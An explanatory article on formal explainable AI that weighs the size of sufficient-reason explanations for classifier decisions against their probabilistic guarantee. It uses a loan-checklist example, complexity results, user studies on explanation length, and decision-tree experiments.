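# Explanation size and confidence: the trade-off when explaining classifier decisions to users

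## What a sufficient reason is, and how its size and guarantee are measured

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a person or thing and returns one decision from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Many classifiers are now built by machine learning, so nobody wrote down the rules they apply, and a person who is refused has good grounds to ask why. One kind of answer, called a sufficient reason, lists a few of the person's features such that anyone who shares them would get the same decision. The field that studies explanations with mathematical guarantees is called formal explainable AI, or formal XAI.

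In its strict form, the guarantee has no exceptions. This often makes the list of features long, because the listed features must keep the decision the same for every combination of values the remaining features could take, however odd. A looser form requires only that the decision stay the same with high probability, say 95%, which can make the list much shorter. Research on probabilistic explanations is largely about how many features can be dropped for a small loss of certainty, and how hard it is to compute the short list.

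### Strict sufficient reasons

Most of the theory uses binary features, which take the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no). An instance is the full list of feature values of the person or thing to classify. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with four features, where the classifier returns 1 exactly when this formula is true:

(x1 or not x3) and (x2 or not x1) and (x4 or x3)

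The formula is given without an interpretation, but it can be read as a lender's checklist. Let x1 mean that the applicant owns a company, x2 that she has filed company accounts, x3 that she is self-employed and x4 that she has sent a payslip. The three brackets require a self-employed applicant to own a company, a company owner to file accounts, and anyone who is not self-employed to send a payslip. The instance (1,1,0,1) is an employee who has sent a payslip, owns a company and has filed its accounts. She satisfies all three brackets, so the classifier approves her.

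Suppose an explanation includes features 1, 2 and 4 but not feature 3. A completion is any instance that keeps the values of the included features and has any values for the rest, so here there are two, (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,1,1). Because the classifier approves both, the set {1,2,4} is a sufficient reason. Its explanation size, the number of features it includes, is 3. The shorter set {1,2} fails this strict test because one of its four completions, (1,1,0,0), is an employee without a payslip, whom the classifier refuses.

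The set {2,3,4} also passes the test, because an employee with a payslip and filed accounts gets approval whether or not she owns the company. It is normal for a decision to have several sufficient reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a college applicant, Greg, who passed the entrance exam, had applied before and had work experience. The admissions classifier has two sufficient reasons for admitting him. One is the exam together with the earlier application, and the other is the exam together with the work experience.

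The term "sufficient reason" became common through that paper, but the notion had appeared two years earlier as the "PI-explanation", named after the prime implicants of logic (sets of conditions that make a formula true and from which no condition can be removed). Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same notion through abduction, reasoning that looks for hypotheses from which an observation would follow. The observation is the classifier's decision and the hypotheses are the feature values, which is why much of the literature uses the term "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth build minimality into the definition, so a set with a superfluous feature is not a reason. Subercaseaux and colleagues treat minimality as a separate requirement, which makes the probabilistic version easier to state.

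### Allowing exceptions

The case for a weaker requirement is clearest with images. An attacker can often change a classifier's prediction by altering a small patch of a picture. A strict sufficient reason has to rule out every such change, so it must cover a large part of the image even if the object that led to the prediction is small. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues use this argument in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) to propose letting the decision change for a small share of the completions. They had already published the definition, under the name "δ-relevant set", in the preprint *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019).

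Write M for the classifier, x for the instance and S for the set of features that the explanation names. The guarantee of S is the probability that a random completion z gets the same decision as x. S is a δ-sufficient reason if

Pr[M(z) = M(x)] ≥ δ, where z is a random completion of S.

If k of the d binary features are in S, there are 2^(d−k) completions. If all completions are equally likely, the guarantee is the number with the same decision divided by 2^(d−k). Setting δ = 1 gives the strict definition. Other authors call the guarantee precision or relevance.

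For the approved applicant there are sixteen possible explanations, from the empty one to the one that names everything:

| Features in the explanation | Completions | Approved | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 5 | 5/16 |
| {1} | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| {2} | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| {3} | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| {4} | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| {1,4} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
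| {2,4} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {3,4} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,4} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,3,4} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {2,3,4} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A user who insists on certainty needs an explanation with three features, while one who accepts a guarantee of 3/4 needs only two, such as {1,2}. The difference is only one feature because the example is small.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) used the same idea in a practical system before the theory was developed. It explains a prediction by a rule under which the classifier almost always gives the same answer. For a film review, the rule might be that the text contains the words "not" and "bad", and the answer "positive". In the paper's examples, a rule must have a precision of at least 0.95. Among the rules that meet this threshold, Ribeiro et al. prefer the one with the largest coverage, which is the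 share of inputs the rule applies to. If every input is equally likely, that rule also names the fewest features, so finding a good anchor and finding a small δ-sufficient reason become the same problem.

An explanation's guarantee depends on the sampling distribution, the rule for filling in the features that the explanation leaves out. The uniform distribution gives each of these features either value with equal probability. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues instead fill in values from real rows of data, while *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) states its definitions for any distribution. Theorists mostly assume the uniform distribution, and the guarantees that follow do too unless the text names another. This assumption is more convenient than realistic. On the lender's checklist, it implies that half of all employees send no payslip.

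The guarantee is also different from the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or old from their opinions of five radio stations. For a listener who likes only the first and fifth stations, the paper's figures give odds of roughly ten thousand to one on "young". Those odds are the classifier's confidence about one listener whose five answers are all known. The guarantee of an explanation is the proportion labeled young among all listeners who give the answers it names. A listener labeled young with 51% confidence counts as much towards it as one labeled with 99.99%. The lender's checklist outputs only yes or no, with no confidence, but its explanations still have guarantees. Neither the guarantee nor the confidence measures whether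 the decision was correct.

### More features can mean less certainty

Adding a feature to a reason can lower its guarantee. The set {3,4} describes an employee with a payslip. The only bracket that can still fail is the one that requires a company owner to file accounts, and it fails in one of the four completions, so the guarantee is 3/4. Adding feature 1, that the applicant owns a company, removes the two completions in which she owns none. Both were approvals, so one approval and one refusal remain, and the guarantee falls to 1/2. Adding feature 2, that she has filed accounts, raises it to 1.

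A property of sets is monotone if a set that has it keeps it whenever elements are added. Being a strict sufficient reason is monotone because adding features to the list only removes completions from the pool, and if everyone in the pool gets the same decision, so does everyone in any part of it. By contrast, the fraction of the pool that gets a given decision can fall when features are added, since the people removed may be mostly those who got that decision. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example with three features. The explanation that names all three and the one that names none both reach a guarantee of 5/8, but removing any single feature from the full list lowers the guarantee below 5/8.

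Adding a feature can lower the guarantee because the guarantee is measured for one decision at a time. Bassan and colleagues prove that the guarantee averaged over all instances is monotone. On the checklist, adding feature 1 to {3,4} raises this average over the sixteen possible applicants from about 0.72 to about 0.81, even though it lowers the guarantee for the applicant above. But the average describes the classifier as a whole, so it doesn't answer her question about her own application.

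### Three meanings of "smallest"

Because of this, "as small as possible" can mean three different things. Izza and colleagues define all of them, for a given δ:

- An explanation is **minimum** if no valid explanation has fewer features.
- It is **subset-minimal** if no proper subset of it is valid.
- It is **locally minimal** if dropping any single feature makes it invalid.

Every minimum explanation is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal one is locally minimal. For the applicant (1,1,0,1), the three notions pick out the same sets at every δ, as the table shows, but for some other applicants they differ.

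For (1,1,1,1), a self-employed company owner with accounts and a payslip, and δ = 1/2, the set {1,3} has a guarantee of exactly 1/2. The guarantee is 3/8 for feature 1 alone, 1/4 for feature 3 alone and 5/16 for the empty set. These are all below δ, so {1,3} is subset-minimal. It is not minimum, because feature 2 alone also reaches 1/2.

The applicant (1,0,0,0) owns a company, has filed no accounts, is an employee and has sent no payslip. The classifier refuses her, so her guarantees are shares of refusals. With δ = 2/3, the set {1,3} is valid because its guarantee is 3/4, and it is locally minimal because feature 1 and feature 3 each reach only 5/8 alone. The empty set is also valid, since the checklist refuses 11 of the 16 possible applicants and 11/16 is more than 2/3. The shortest explanation therefore names no features and amounts to telling her that most applicants are refused, which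 is true but not very helpful.

Ignatiev and colleagues find strict reasons with a deletion procedure. It starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping a feature only if the explanation fails without it. For the approved applicant, dropping feature 1 leaves {2,3,4}, which is still sufficient, and no other feature can then be dropped. Trying feature 3 first would have produced {1,2,4} instead. The procedure needs only d checks for d features, and monotonicity ensures that the result is subset-minimal, because if no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be either.

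Below δ = 1 that last step fails. If the procedure runs on the refused applicant with δ = 2/3 and tries features 2, 4, 1 and 3 in that order, it drops 2 and 4, cannot drop 1 or 3, and stops at two features, although zero would be enough. To confirm that no smaller subset of the remaining features works, an algorithm may have to check them all, and a set of 20 features has more than a million subsets. The problem may be small in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the explanations from such a procedure were subset-minimal. That figure does not measure how many were minimum. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that even for strict reasons, finding a minimum one is generally harder than finding a subset-minimal one, because it means comparing all the candidates.

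### Searching and counting

Finding a small δ-sufficient reason requires searching among the possible sets of features and counting, for each candidate set, how many completions get the same decision. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, has separate terms for searching and counting.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Trying all subsets of d features is not polynomial, because the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users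 who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. As of December 2026, no one knows whether such algorithms exist, which is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists think they don't, so hardness results about explanations usually take the form "no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP".

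The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems. For example, deciding whether there is a group of 300 mutual friends is an NP problem, and counting all such groups is the corresponding #P problem. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since knowing the number includes knowing whether it is zero. Another post on the same blog, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), notes that nobody knows whether #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. Computing a guarantee exactly is a counting problem of this kind. If an application form has 60 yes-or-no features and the explanation names 10, there are 2^50 completions (ways to fill in the other 50), more than a thousand trillion, and for many classifiers no known shortcut avoids the count.

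Wäldchen and colleagues show that, for general classifiers, the search and the count each add to the difficulty. They also observe that drawing completions at random and noting how many get the same decision usually gives a good estimate of the guarantee. Sampling cannot reliably determine whether the guarantee reaches δ when the true value is extremely close to δ, but they think applications do not necessarily need to settle those cases.

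## Experiments on how people handle longer and shorter explanations

Giving up some certainty for a shorter explanation makes sense only if readers mind extra features more than the lost certainty. Subercaseaux and colleagues assume that they do, and therefore allow a tolerance around the target guarantee, which makes short explanations computable for linear models. In their example, a bank customer who was refused a loan asks for a list of features such that the bank also refuses 95% of the applicants who share them. They expect that she would not particularly care if the true figure were 94.9997% and that a longer list would bother her more, but they did not test this on users.

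The claim is easy to believe for those numbers. Among a million matching applicants, the bank would refuse 950,000 in one case and 949,997 in the other, and a letter that rounds to whole percentages would read the same. But tolerances in practice may have to be much larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues write that their method already takes a lot of computation with 500 features and a tolerance of 0.1 (ten percentage points), and a smaller tolerance makes it slower. With that tolerance, a customer who asked for 95% could get 85%, which means three times as many exceptions, and it is much less obvious that she wouldn't mind.

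### Reading time and accuracy

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how the length of an explanation affects its readers. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and assigned 100 to each of six experiments. All the questions were about aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one version a computer recommended food to an alien, and in the other it recommended medicine. Participants saw some facts about the alien, the recommendation, and a list of rules linking conditions (such as a rainy weekend) to what the alien should get. They then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

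Two of the six experiments, one with food and one with medicine, varied the length of the list, using 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medicine version, so a ten-line explanation took about half a minute longer than a two-line one. People also liked longer lists less, rating ten-line lists 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than two-line lists on a ten-point scale. Accuracy fell with length in both versions, but only the drop in the medicine version was statistically significant after correcting for the thirty tests the researchers ran.

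A year later, largely the same team recruited 900 people for a bigger study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Depending on the question, participants had to predict what the computer would recommend, check a recommendation as before, or say whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines. This time each extra line added only about one second, or eight to nine seconds between the shortest list and the longest. The paper's text describes this effect as significant only for food, but the p-values in its table point to medicine instead. Length had no detectable effect on accuracy.

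The kind of question mattered much more. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer than predictions, and the odds of a correct answer were a fifth to a quarter as high. A refused loan applicant is likely to ask this kind of question, since she will want to know whether the bank would have approved her with a higher income or a smaller loan.

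The results of these studies describe careful readers who could already do the task, so they don't show that long explanations are harmless whenever people have time. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people who found a list difficult could spend longer on it. Someone skimming a refusal letter may stop reading instead. The researchers also removed anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 people in the earlier study and 367 of the 900 in the later one. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), in which longer explanations made it harder for people to predict a model's output accurately. The ratings also need some caution because Mechanical Turk pays by the task. Lage and colleagues point out that participants may have disliked the slow questions because they earned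 less per minute on them.

These lists also differ from sufficient reasons. Each line in the alien experiments covers a separate case, and the reader has to find the one that applies. A sufficient reason is a single rule whose conditions are all true of the person who receives it. Making it longer adds conditions to that rule, whereas the experiments on length added whole rules or more outcomes per rule. The extra seconds per line therefore don't measure how much time an extra feature would add. The alien rules also had no exceptions, so participants never had to deal with a guarantee below 100%.

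Unfamiliar concepts slow people down too. In some experiments, the rules used a new term defined on a separate line, such as "windy" for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. Each new concept added 5 to 8 seconds, more than an extra line did in either study. Participants were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition wherever it applied, even though this made the lines longer. The number of features may therefore be a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to read. A loan applicant might read four familiar features, such as her age and salary, faster than one called "revolving utilization".

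### Applying an explanation to other people

Anchors, with their 95% threshold, are much closer to sufficient reasons than the alien rules are. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with their earlier method LIME, which lists features with weights showing how much each raised or lowered the prediction. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course.

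Two of the tasks used classifiers, one predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the other whether a released prisoner will be rearrested. The students first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at a second. After each step they predicted the classifier's answers for ten new people. The other two tasks used a system that answers questions about a picture. The researchers asked the students to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident, and measured how many questions the students answered and how many of those answers were correct. The table shows the results before any explanation and after one.

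| Task | Correct: no explanation | Correct: LIME | Correct: anchor | Answered: no explanation | Answered: LIME | Answered: anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 79.6% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 63.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 30.8% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

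Students with an anchor answered fewer questions but were nearly always right. They could check whether a new person met the rule's conditions, and if not, they knew the rule didn't apply. LIME doesn't show where its explanation stops applying, and on the first picture it made students more willing to answer but slightly less accurate than they were with no explanation. Students were also faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 29 with LIME.

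This is good evidence that people can use a short rule even if it allows exceptions. It doesn't establish how short the rule should be, because the two kinds of explanation were about the same size. LIME listed at most five features, and the anchors had one to five conditions. Every anchor also had to meet the same 95% threshold, so the study could not show whether students would have done worse with a threshold of 85%.

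Adding a second anchor to the explanation seems to have made students more willing to answer but not more accurate. On the income task, the share of questions they answered rose from 43% to 62%, while the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87%. The sample was small, with 26 students divided between two methods.

At the end, 21 of the 26 students said they preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more accurate with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but had done better with anchors. In this study, most people preferred the explanation that worked better for them, but this need not be true in general.

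### Preferring a short explanation and understanding the decision

The most direct evidence that people like short explanations comes from *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025). In its study, 130 people each imagined planning two meetings with three colleagues. A computer had scheduled the meetings for the afternoon and evening, and it explained why this was better than noon and afternoon. The length of an explanation was the number of people whose preferences it cited. One group compared explanations of length two and three, and the other compared explanations of length two and four.

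After the researchers removed three people who failed both attention checks, 41 of 64 participants (64%) found an explanation of length two easier to understand than one of length three. In the group that compared length two with length four, 51 of 63 (81%) found the shorter explanation easier. The figures were almost the same when participants said which explanation they would give to somebody else. So the preference for the shorter explanation grew with the difference in length, though about a third of the first group preferred the longer one.

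Rachmut and colleagues predicted that people would prefer shorter explanations and understand them better, and they regard the results as strong support. But they asked participants only which explanation seemed easier and which they would pass on. They did not report a test of whether people understood the schedule, for example by asking what would happen if a colleague's preferences changed. The shorter explanation may also have been just as certain as the longer one. In the paper's method, an explanation can leave out a preference if the remaining ones are enough to prove that the alternative is worse. Choosing between such explanations resembles choosing between two strict sufficient reasons of different sizes. The bank customer has a harder choice, because her shorter list comes with more exceptions.

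Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found a less consistent preference. The study compared full explanations of what a robot did with shorter ones that gave only the reasons for choosing one action over another. In an example about fetching coffee, the full explanation has six parts and the short one has two. The analysis covered 104 people and six scenarios, which involved either a pancake-making robot or a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the short explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

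One of the scenarios in which the full version did better shows how shortening can go wrong. The robot flips a pancake, and the short explanation compares this with flipping it by throwing it in the air. It leaves out that the pancake was ready, because that is required either way. Winikoff suggests that participants weren't thinking about throwing the pancake, so the explanation answered a question they did not have. Similarly, the set of features with the highest guarantee for its size may leave out the one a loan applicant was wondering about.

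People who got the short explanations trusted the robots more, with a median of 3.5 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale for the pancake robot. But they reported a better understanding in only one of the six scenarios, and the study relied on self-reports. Participants who got no explanation trusted the robots about as much as those who got one, and in two scenarios were more confident that the robot had acted correctly than people who had read the full explanation. Trust is therefore a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because an explanation may lower trust by giving people something to disagree with.

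In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) looked more closely at what people understood. Their 17 participants listened to songs chosen by a music recommender and read explanations on paper. The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of these explanations. Soundness, or "nothing but the truth", is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system. Completeness, or "the whole truth", is how much of the system the explanation covers. The recommender combined 100 decision trees to choose the songs. The most accurate explanations described this process, and the least accurate replaced it with a single tree that used only one feature of the music.

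The researchers scored each participant by the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones. People with the fullest and most accurate explanations got three of the four highest scores, and most of the group given a medium level of detail scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected medium detail to work best and the fullest explanations to overwhelm people. Participants also found very inaccurate explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. The study had only 17 people in four groups, so the results are only suggestive, but they do count against the idea that simpler explanations are always better.

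A short explanation of a loan refusal can be incomplete, unsound or both. If a bank lists three features and adds that it refuses 95% of applicants who share them, the explanation is incomplete but sound. It would be unsound if the bank instead said that those features determined the decision, because 5% of applicants who share them get a loan. Shortening the list does not by itself make an explanation false, but leaving out the percentage can.

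An explanation can leave out something important even if everything in it is true. The employee approved under the lender's checklist may well prefer the shorter explanation, which names only her company and its accounts and has a guarantee of 3/4, to the certain one, which adds her payslip. But if she reapplies next year as an employee without a payslip, the lender will refuse her, and she could have foreseen this only from the longer explanation.

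A compromise is to start with a short list and let people ask for more. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a study of explanations about the data behind an AI system, some participants could open further detail step by step. They took in significantly more content than people who saw only a summary, but reported a similar mental load. People who saw all the detail at once were not reliably better at criticizing the data than those who saw a summary. Participants found the summaries most comfortable, though the researchers note that a comfortable explanation is not necessarily an adequate one. For loans, this suggests that the bank could first offer a short explanation with a 90% guarantee, then a longer one with a higher guarantee on request.

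### Older evidence from psychology

Research on formal explanations often cites psychology for a limit on length. Subercaseaux and colleagues credit George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* with the view that an explanation of more than nine features is probably too large for people. Nine is the upper end of the range in the title, but Miller was writing about how many items people can tell apart or keep in mind at once, not about explanations. His evidence came from tasks such as identifying tones and repeating lists from memory.

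A reader with a printed explanation doesn't have to remember every feature, so nine is not a strict limit. People also group things they know into larger units, or chunks, so several features can take up one item in memory. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, an applicant might think of her salary, her employer and her years in the job as one fact, that she has steady work. Miller's paper supports keeping explanations fairly short but gives no reason to stop at nine features.

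Tania Lombrozo's 2007 paper *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* seems closer to the bank customer's choice, since it is about how people weigh simplicity against probability. Lombrozo found that people like explanations to be both simple and probable, but when the two conflict, they want disproportionately strong evidence to accept the more complex one. This seems to support the view that people will give up some probability for a shorter explanation.

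But the probability in those experiments differs from the guarantee δ. If a patient has a rash and a fever, one illness might explain both symptoms, or the patient might have two illnesses. The probability of either explanation is the chance that the patient has the illness or illnesses it names. In a loan explanation, the listed features come from the application, so they are not in doubt. The guarantee is the proportion of other applicants with those features who would get the same decision.

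Length also affects the two probabilities differently. Adding a second illness to a diagnosis can only lower the chance that the whole diagnosis is true, whereas adding a feature to a loan explanation usually raises its guarantee but can sometimes lower it. Distrusting complicated diagnoses may therefore be sensible, because they are less likely to be true, but that is no reason to prefer a shorter loan explanation with more exceptions.

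### An experiment that would test the premise

None of these experiments varied both the size of an explanation and its stated guarantee, so none measured how much of the guarantee people would give up for a shorter explanation. An experiment could measure this by pairing explanations of 3, 6 and 12 features with guarantees of 100%, 95%, 90% and 85%, in every combination. In most classifiers, longer explanations have higher guarantees, so the researchers would have to construct classifiers in which every combination occurs to avoid showing anyone a false percentage.

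One group of participants would choose from pairs of explanations, in which one is shorter and the other has a higher guarantee. Their choices would show how many percentage points of the guarantee people give up to avoid one more feature. If most people accepted 90% instead of 95% to drop a single feature, the premise would hold at a tolerance that makes a practical difference.

People in a separate group would see one explanation at a time and predict the classifier's decisions for new applicants. Some applicants would have all the listed features. For the others, the correct answer would be that the explanation doesn't determine the decision. The researchers would also ask how many out of 100 matching applicants the bank would refuse. Anyone who answers 100 after reading "85%" has misunderstood the guarantee. To avoid the problem with pay that Lage and colleagues noticed, participants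 should earn money for correct answers and lose nothing by reading slowly.

Experiments could favor either long or short explanations, because the two lead to different mistakes. Suppose readers misjudge each condition 2% of the time. With three features and an 85% guarantee, a reader checks every condition correctly 94% of the time, and the classifier refuses a matching applicant 85% of the time, so her prediction is right in 80% of cases. With twelve features and complete certainty, her prediction is right in 78% of cases, slightly fewer than with the short explanation, because she has more conditions to check. If she misjudges each condition only 1% of the time, she predicts correctly in 82% of cases with the short explanation and 89% with the long one. Which explanation helps people understand a decision better therefore depends on how often they misread a condition, and it could differ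 from the one they would choose.

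## How much size a little probability buys: a constructed score and trained classifiers

A slightly weaker guarantee shortens some classifiers' explanations far more than others'. In an example by Subercaseaux and colleagues, lowering the guarantee by less than one part in a million cuts the explanation from 251 features to one. In trained classifiers, lowering it by five percentage points sometimes removes most of the features and sometimes almost none.

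### One heavy feature and 999 light ones

The example is a linear model, which adds up the weights of the features whose value is 1 and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. It has 1,000 binary features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, and the other 999 have a weight of 1 each. It resembles a credit score that gives 1,000 points for owning a house outright and one point for each of 999 minor items. The instance has the value 1 for every feature, so its total is 1,999 and the output is yes.

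A strict sufficient reason has to hold even if every feature it leaves out is 0. Without the first feature, the other 999 cannot reach 1,250, so the explanation must include it. It also needs 250 of the light features for the remaining 250 points, so the minimum is 251 features.

Now suppose the explanation names only the first feature. Under the uniform distribution, the other 999 behave like tosses of a fair coin. On average 499.5 of them come up 1, and the answer changes only if fewer than 250 do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random values strays from its average, says that the number of heads in n tosses falls t or more below its average with probability at most

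exp(−2t²/n).

With t = 249.5 and n = 999, the exponent is about −124.6, so the probability is below 10^−54. Subercaseaux and colleagues use a looser bound, 2·exp(−t²/(3μ)), where μ = 499.5 is the average. Their calculation misprints the deviation as 445 − 250 and the final bound as 2·10^14, which should be a negative power of ten. With the correct deviation of 249.5, their bound is about 2·10^−18. Both bounds put the probability of failure far below the 10^−6 implied by their stated guarantee of 0.999999.

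So 250 of the 251 features in the strict explanation only rule out an event that would practically never happen. This assumes that the light features are independent and evenly split, which is rarely true of real applicants.

### A gap that grows with the number of features

Lowering the guarantee can also make explanations much smaller when both guarantees fall short of certainty. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any δ between 0 and 1 and any increase ε that keeps δ + ε at or below 1, some linear models need far more features for δ + ε than for δ. With d features in total, the ratio between the two minimum sizes can be nearly √d, growing at least as fast as d^(1/2 − c) for any positive c.

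The proof uses a model with one feature of weight 1, n features of weight 1/m and a threshold of 2. Every feature of the instance is 1. If the explanation names only the heavy feature, the answer stays yes when at least m of the n light features are 1. The guarantee is therefore the probability of at least m heads in n coin tosses, and n and m can be chosen so that it lies between δ and δ + ε/2.

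Naming a light feature is like setting one coin to heads. This changes the answer only if that coin would have shown tails and the others show exactly m − 1 heads. With n coins, the chance of any exact number of heads is at most about 1/√n, so each extra feature raises the guarantee by at most this much. Raising the guarantee by the remaining ε/2 therefore takes at least about (ε/2)·√n extra features, while the explanation for δ needed only one feature.

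A small case shows the numbers. With a hundred light features of weight 1/50, exact binomial probabilities give these guarantees:

| Features in the explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% |
| 2 | 58.0% |
| 4 | 65.8% |
| 6 | 73.1% |
| 11 | 87.7% |
| 13 | 91.7% |
| 16 | 95.9% |
| 21 | 99.1% |
| 51 | 100% |

The smallest explanation that reaches a 90% guarantee has 13 features. Reaching 95% takes three more, reaching 99% takes another five, and the last percentage point takes another 30. Larger models need more extra features for the same gain. In this model, three extra features raise the guarantee from 54% by at least ten points. In a model with 10,000 light features of weight 1/5,000, the same rise takes 26. That model needs about 230 features for a 99% guarantee and 5,001 for certainty.

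Accepting slightly less than certainty shortens the explanation much more for the 1,000-feature score than for the model with a hundred light features, because the score's typical completion is far above the threshold. Once the explanation names the heavy feature, the average total is 1,499.5, almost 16 standard deviations above 1,250. In the model with a hundred light features, the average total is exactly 2, equal to the threshold, so nearly half of the completions get a no and the explanation must also name light features to reach a high probability.

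### Dropping features one at a time

For trained classifiers, Izza and colleagues adapt the deletion procedure used to find strict sufficient reasons. Their version drops a feature if the guarantee without it is still at least δ, and it can start from a strict sufficient reason instead of the full list of features.

The method is meant to return a locally minimal explanation, but as printed it makes only one pass over the features, which is not always enough. With δ = 7/8, it can fail for the applicant whom the lender's checklist refuses, an employee who owns a company and has sent neither accounts nor a payslip. If the method tries dropping features 2, 4, 3 and 1 in that order, it drops feature 2, keeps features 4 and 3 because dropping either would lower the guarantee to 3/4, then drops feature 1 and returns {3,4}. But feature 4 alone, the missing payslip, already has a guarantee of 7/8.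 Feature 3 was needed only while feature 1 was still there. Repeating the pass until no more features can be dropped solves the problem.

The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza and colleagues give an example of a decision tree with three features and a threshold of 70%. Removing the third feature first leaves an explanation with the other two, although the third would have been enough by itself. Both papers therefore use a heuristic that tries to remove the least important features first.

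### Decision trees

A decision tree tests features one after another, and each path of tests ends in a decision. This makes guarantees easy to compute, since every completion follows exactly one path and the program can count the completions on each. Izza and colleagues trained trees on seven public data sets and explained up to 500 instances from each. Besides dropping features one at a time, they used a logic solver to search for the smallest explanation. The table shows the average size of the solver's explanations at three thresholds, with the average guarantee in brackets.

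| Data set | What the tree predicts | 100% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | whether an email is spam | 7.4 | 3.7 (96.1%) | 2.4 (92.4%) |
| kr-vs-kp | the outcome of a chess endgame | 4.8 | 3.9 (98.1%) | 3.2 (95.4%) |
| adult | whether a person earns over $50,000 | 6.8 | 6.2 (98.4%) | 5.6 (94.6%) |
| texture | the type of surface in an image | 6.2 | 5.4 (99.3%) | 5.4 (98.5%) |
| dermatology | a skin disease | 4.4 | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.0 (98.8%) |
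| letter | a capital letter | 8.2 | 8.0 (99.6%) | 7.7 (97.7%) |
| soybean | a plant disease | 6.4 | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.1%) |

On spambase, lowering the required guarantee from 100% to 95% halves the size of the explanation, and lowering it to 90% removes two thirds of the features. On letter, lowering it to 90% removes half a feature on average. Explanations on letter still have an average guarantee of 97.7% (in brackets) at that threshold, because in most cases removing one more feature would have taken the guarantee below 90%.

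The three data sets with the largest relative savings, spambase, kr-vs-kp and adult, are the only ones with two possible decisions. This makes sense, because a random completion is more likely to produce the right decision out of two than the right letter out of 26. With only seven data sets, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

Averages also hide large differences between individuals. On adult, the longest of the solver's explanations has 11 features at all three thresholds, so the person who receives it would not get a shorter one by accepting 90%.

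The simple procedure did almost as well as the solver. Its explanations were at most 0.2 features longer on average. In every test, at least 96% of them were subset-minimal. It took about a hundredth of a second per explanation, whereas the solver averaged up to 18 seconds.

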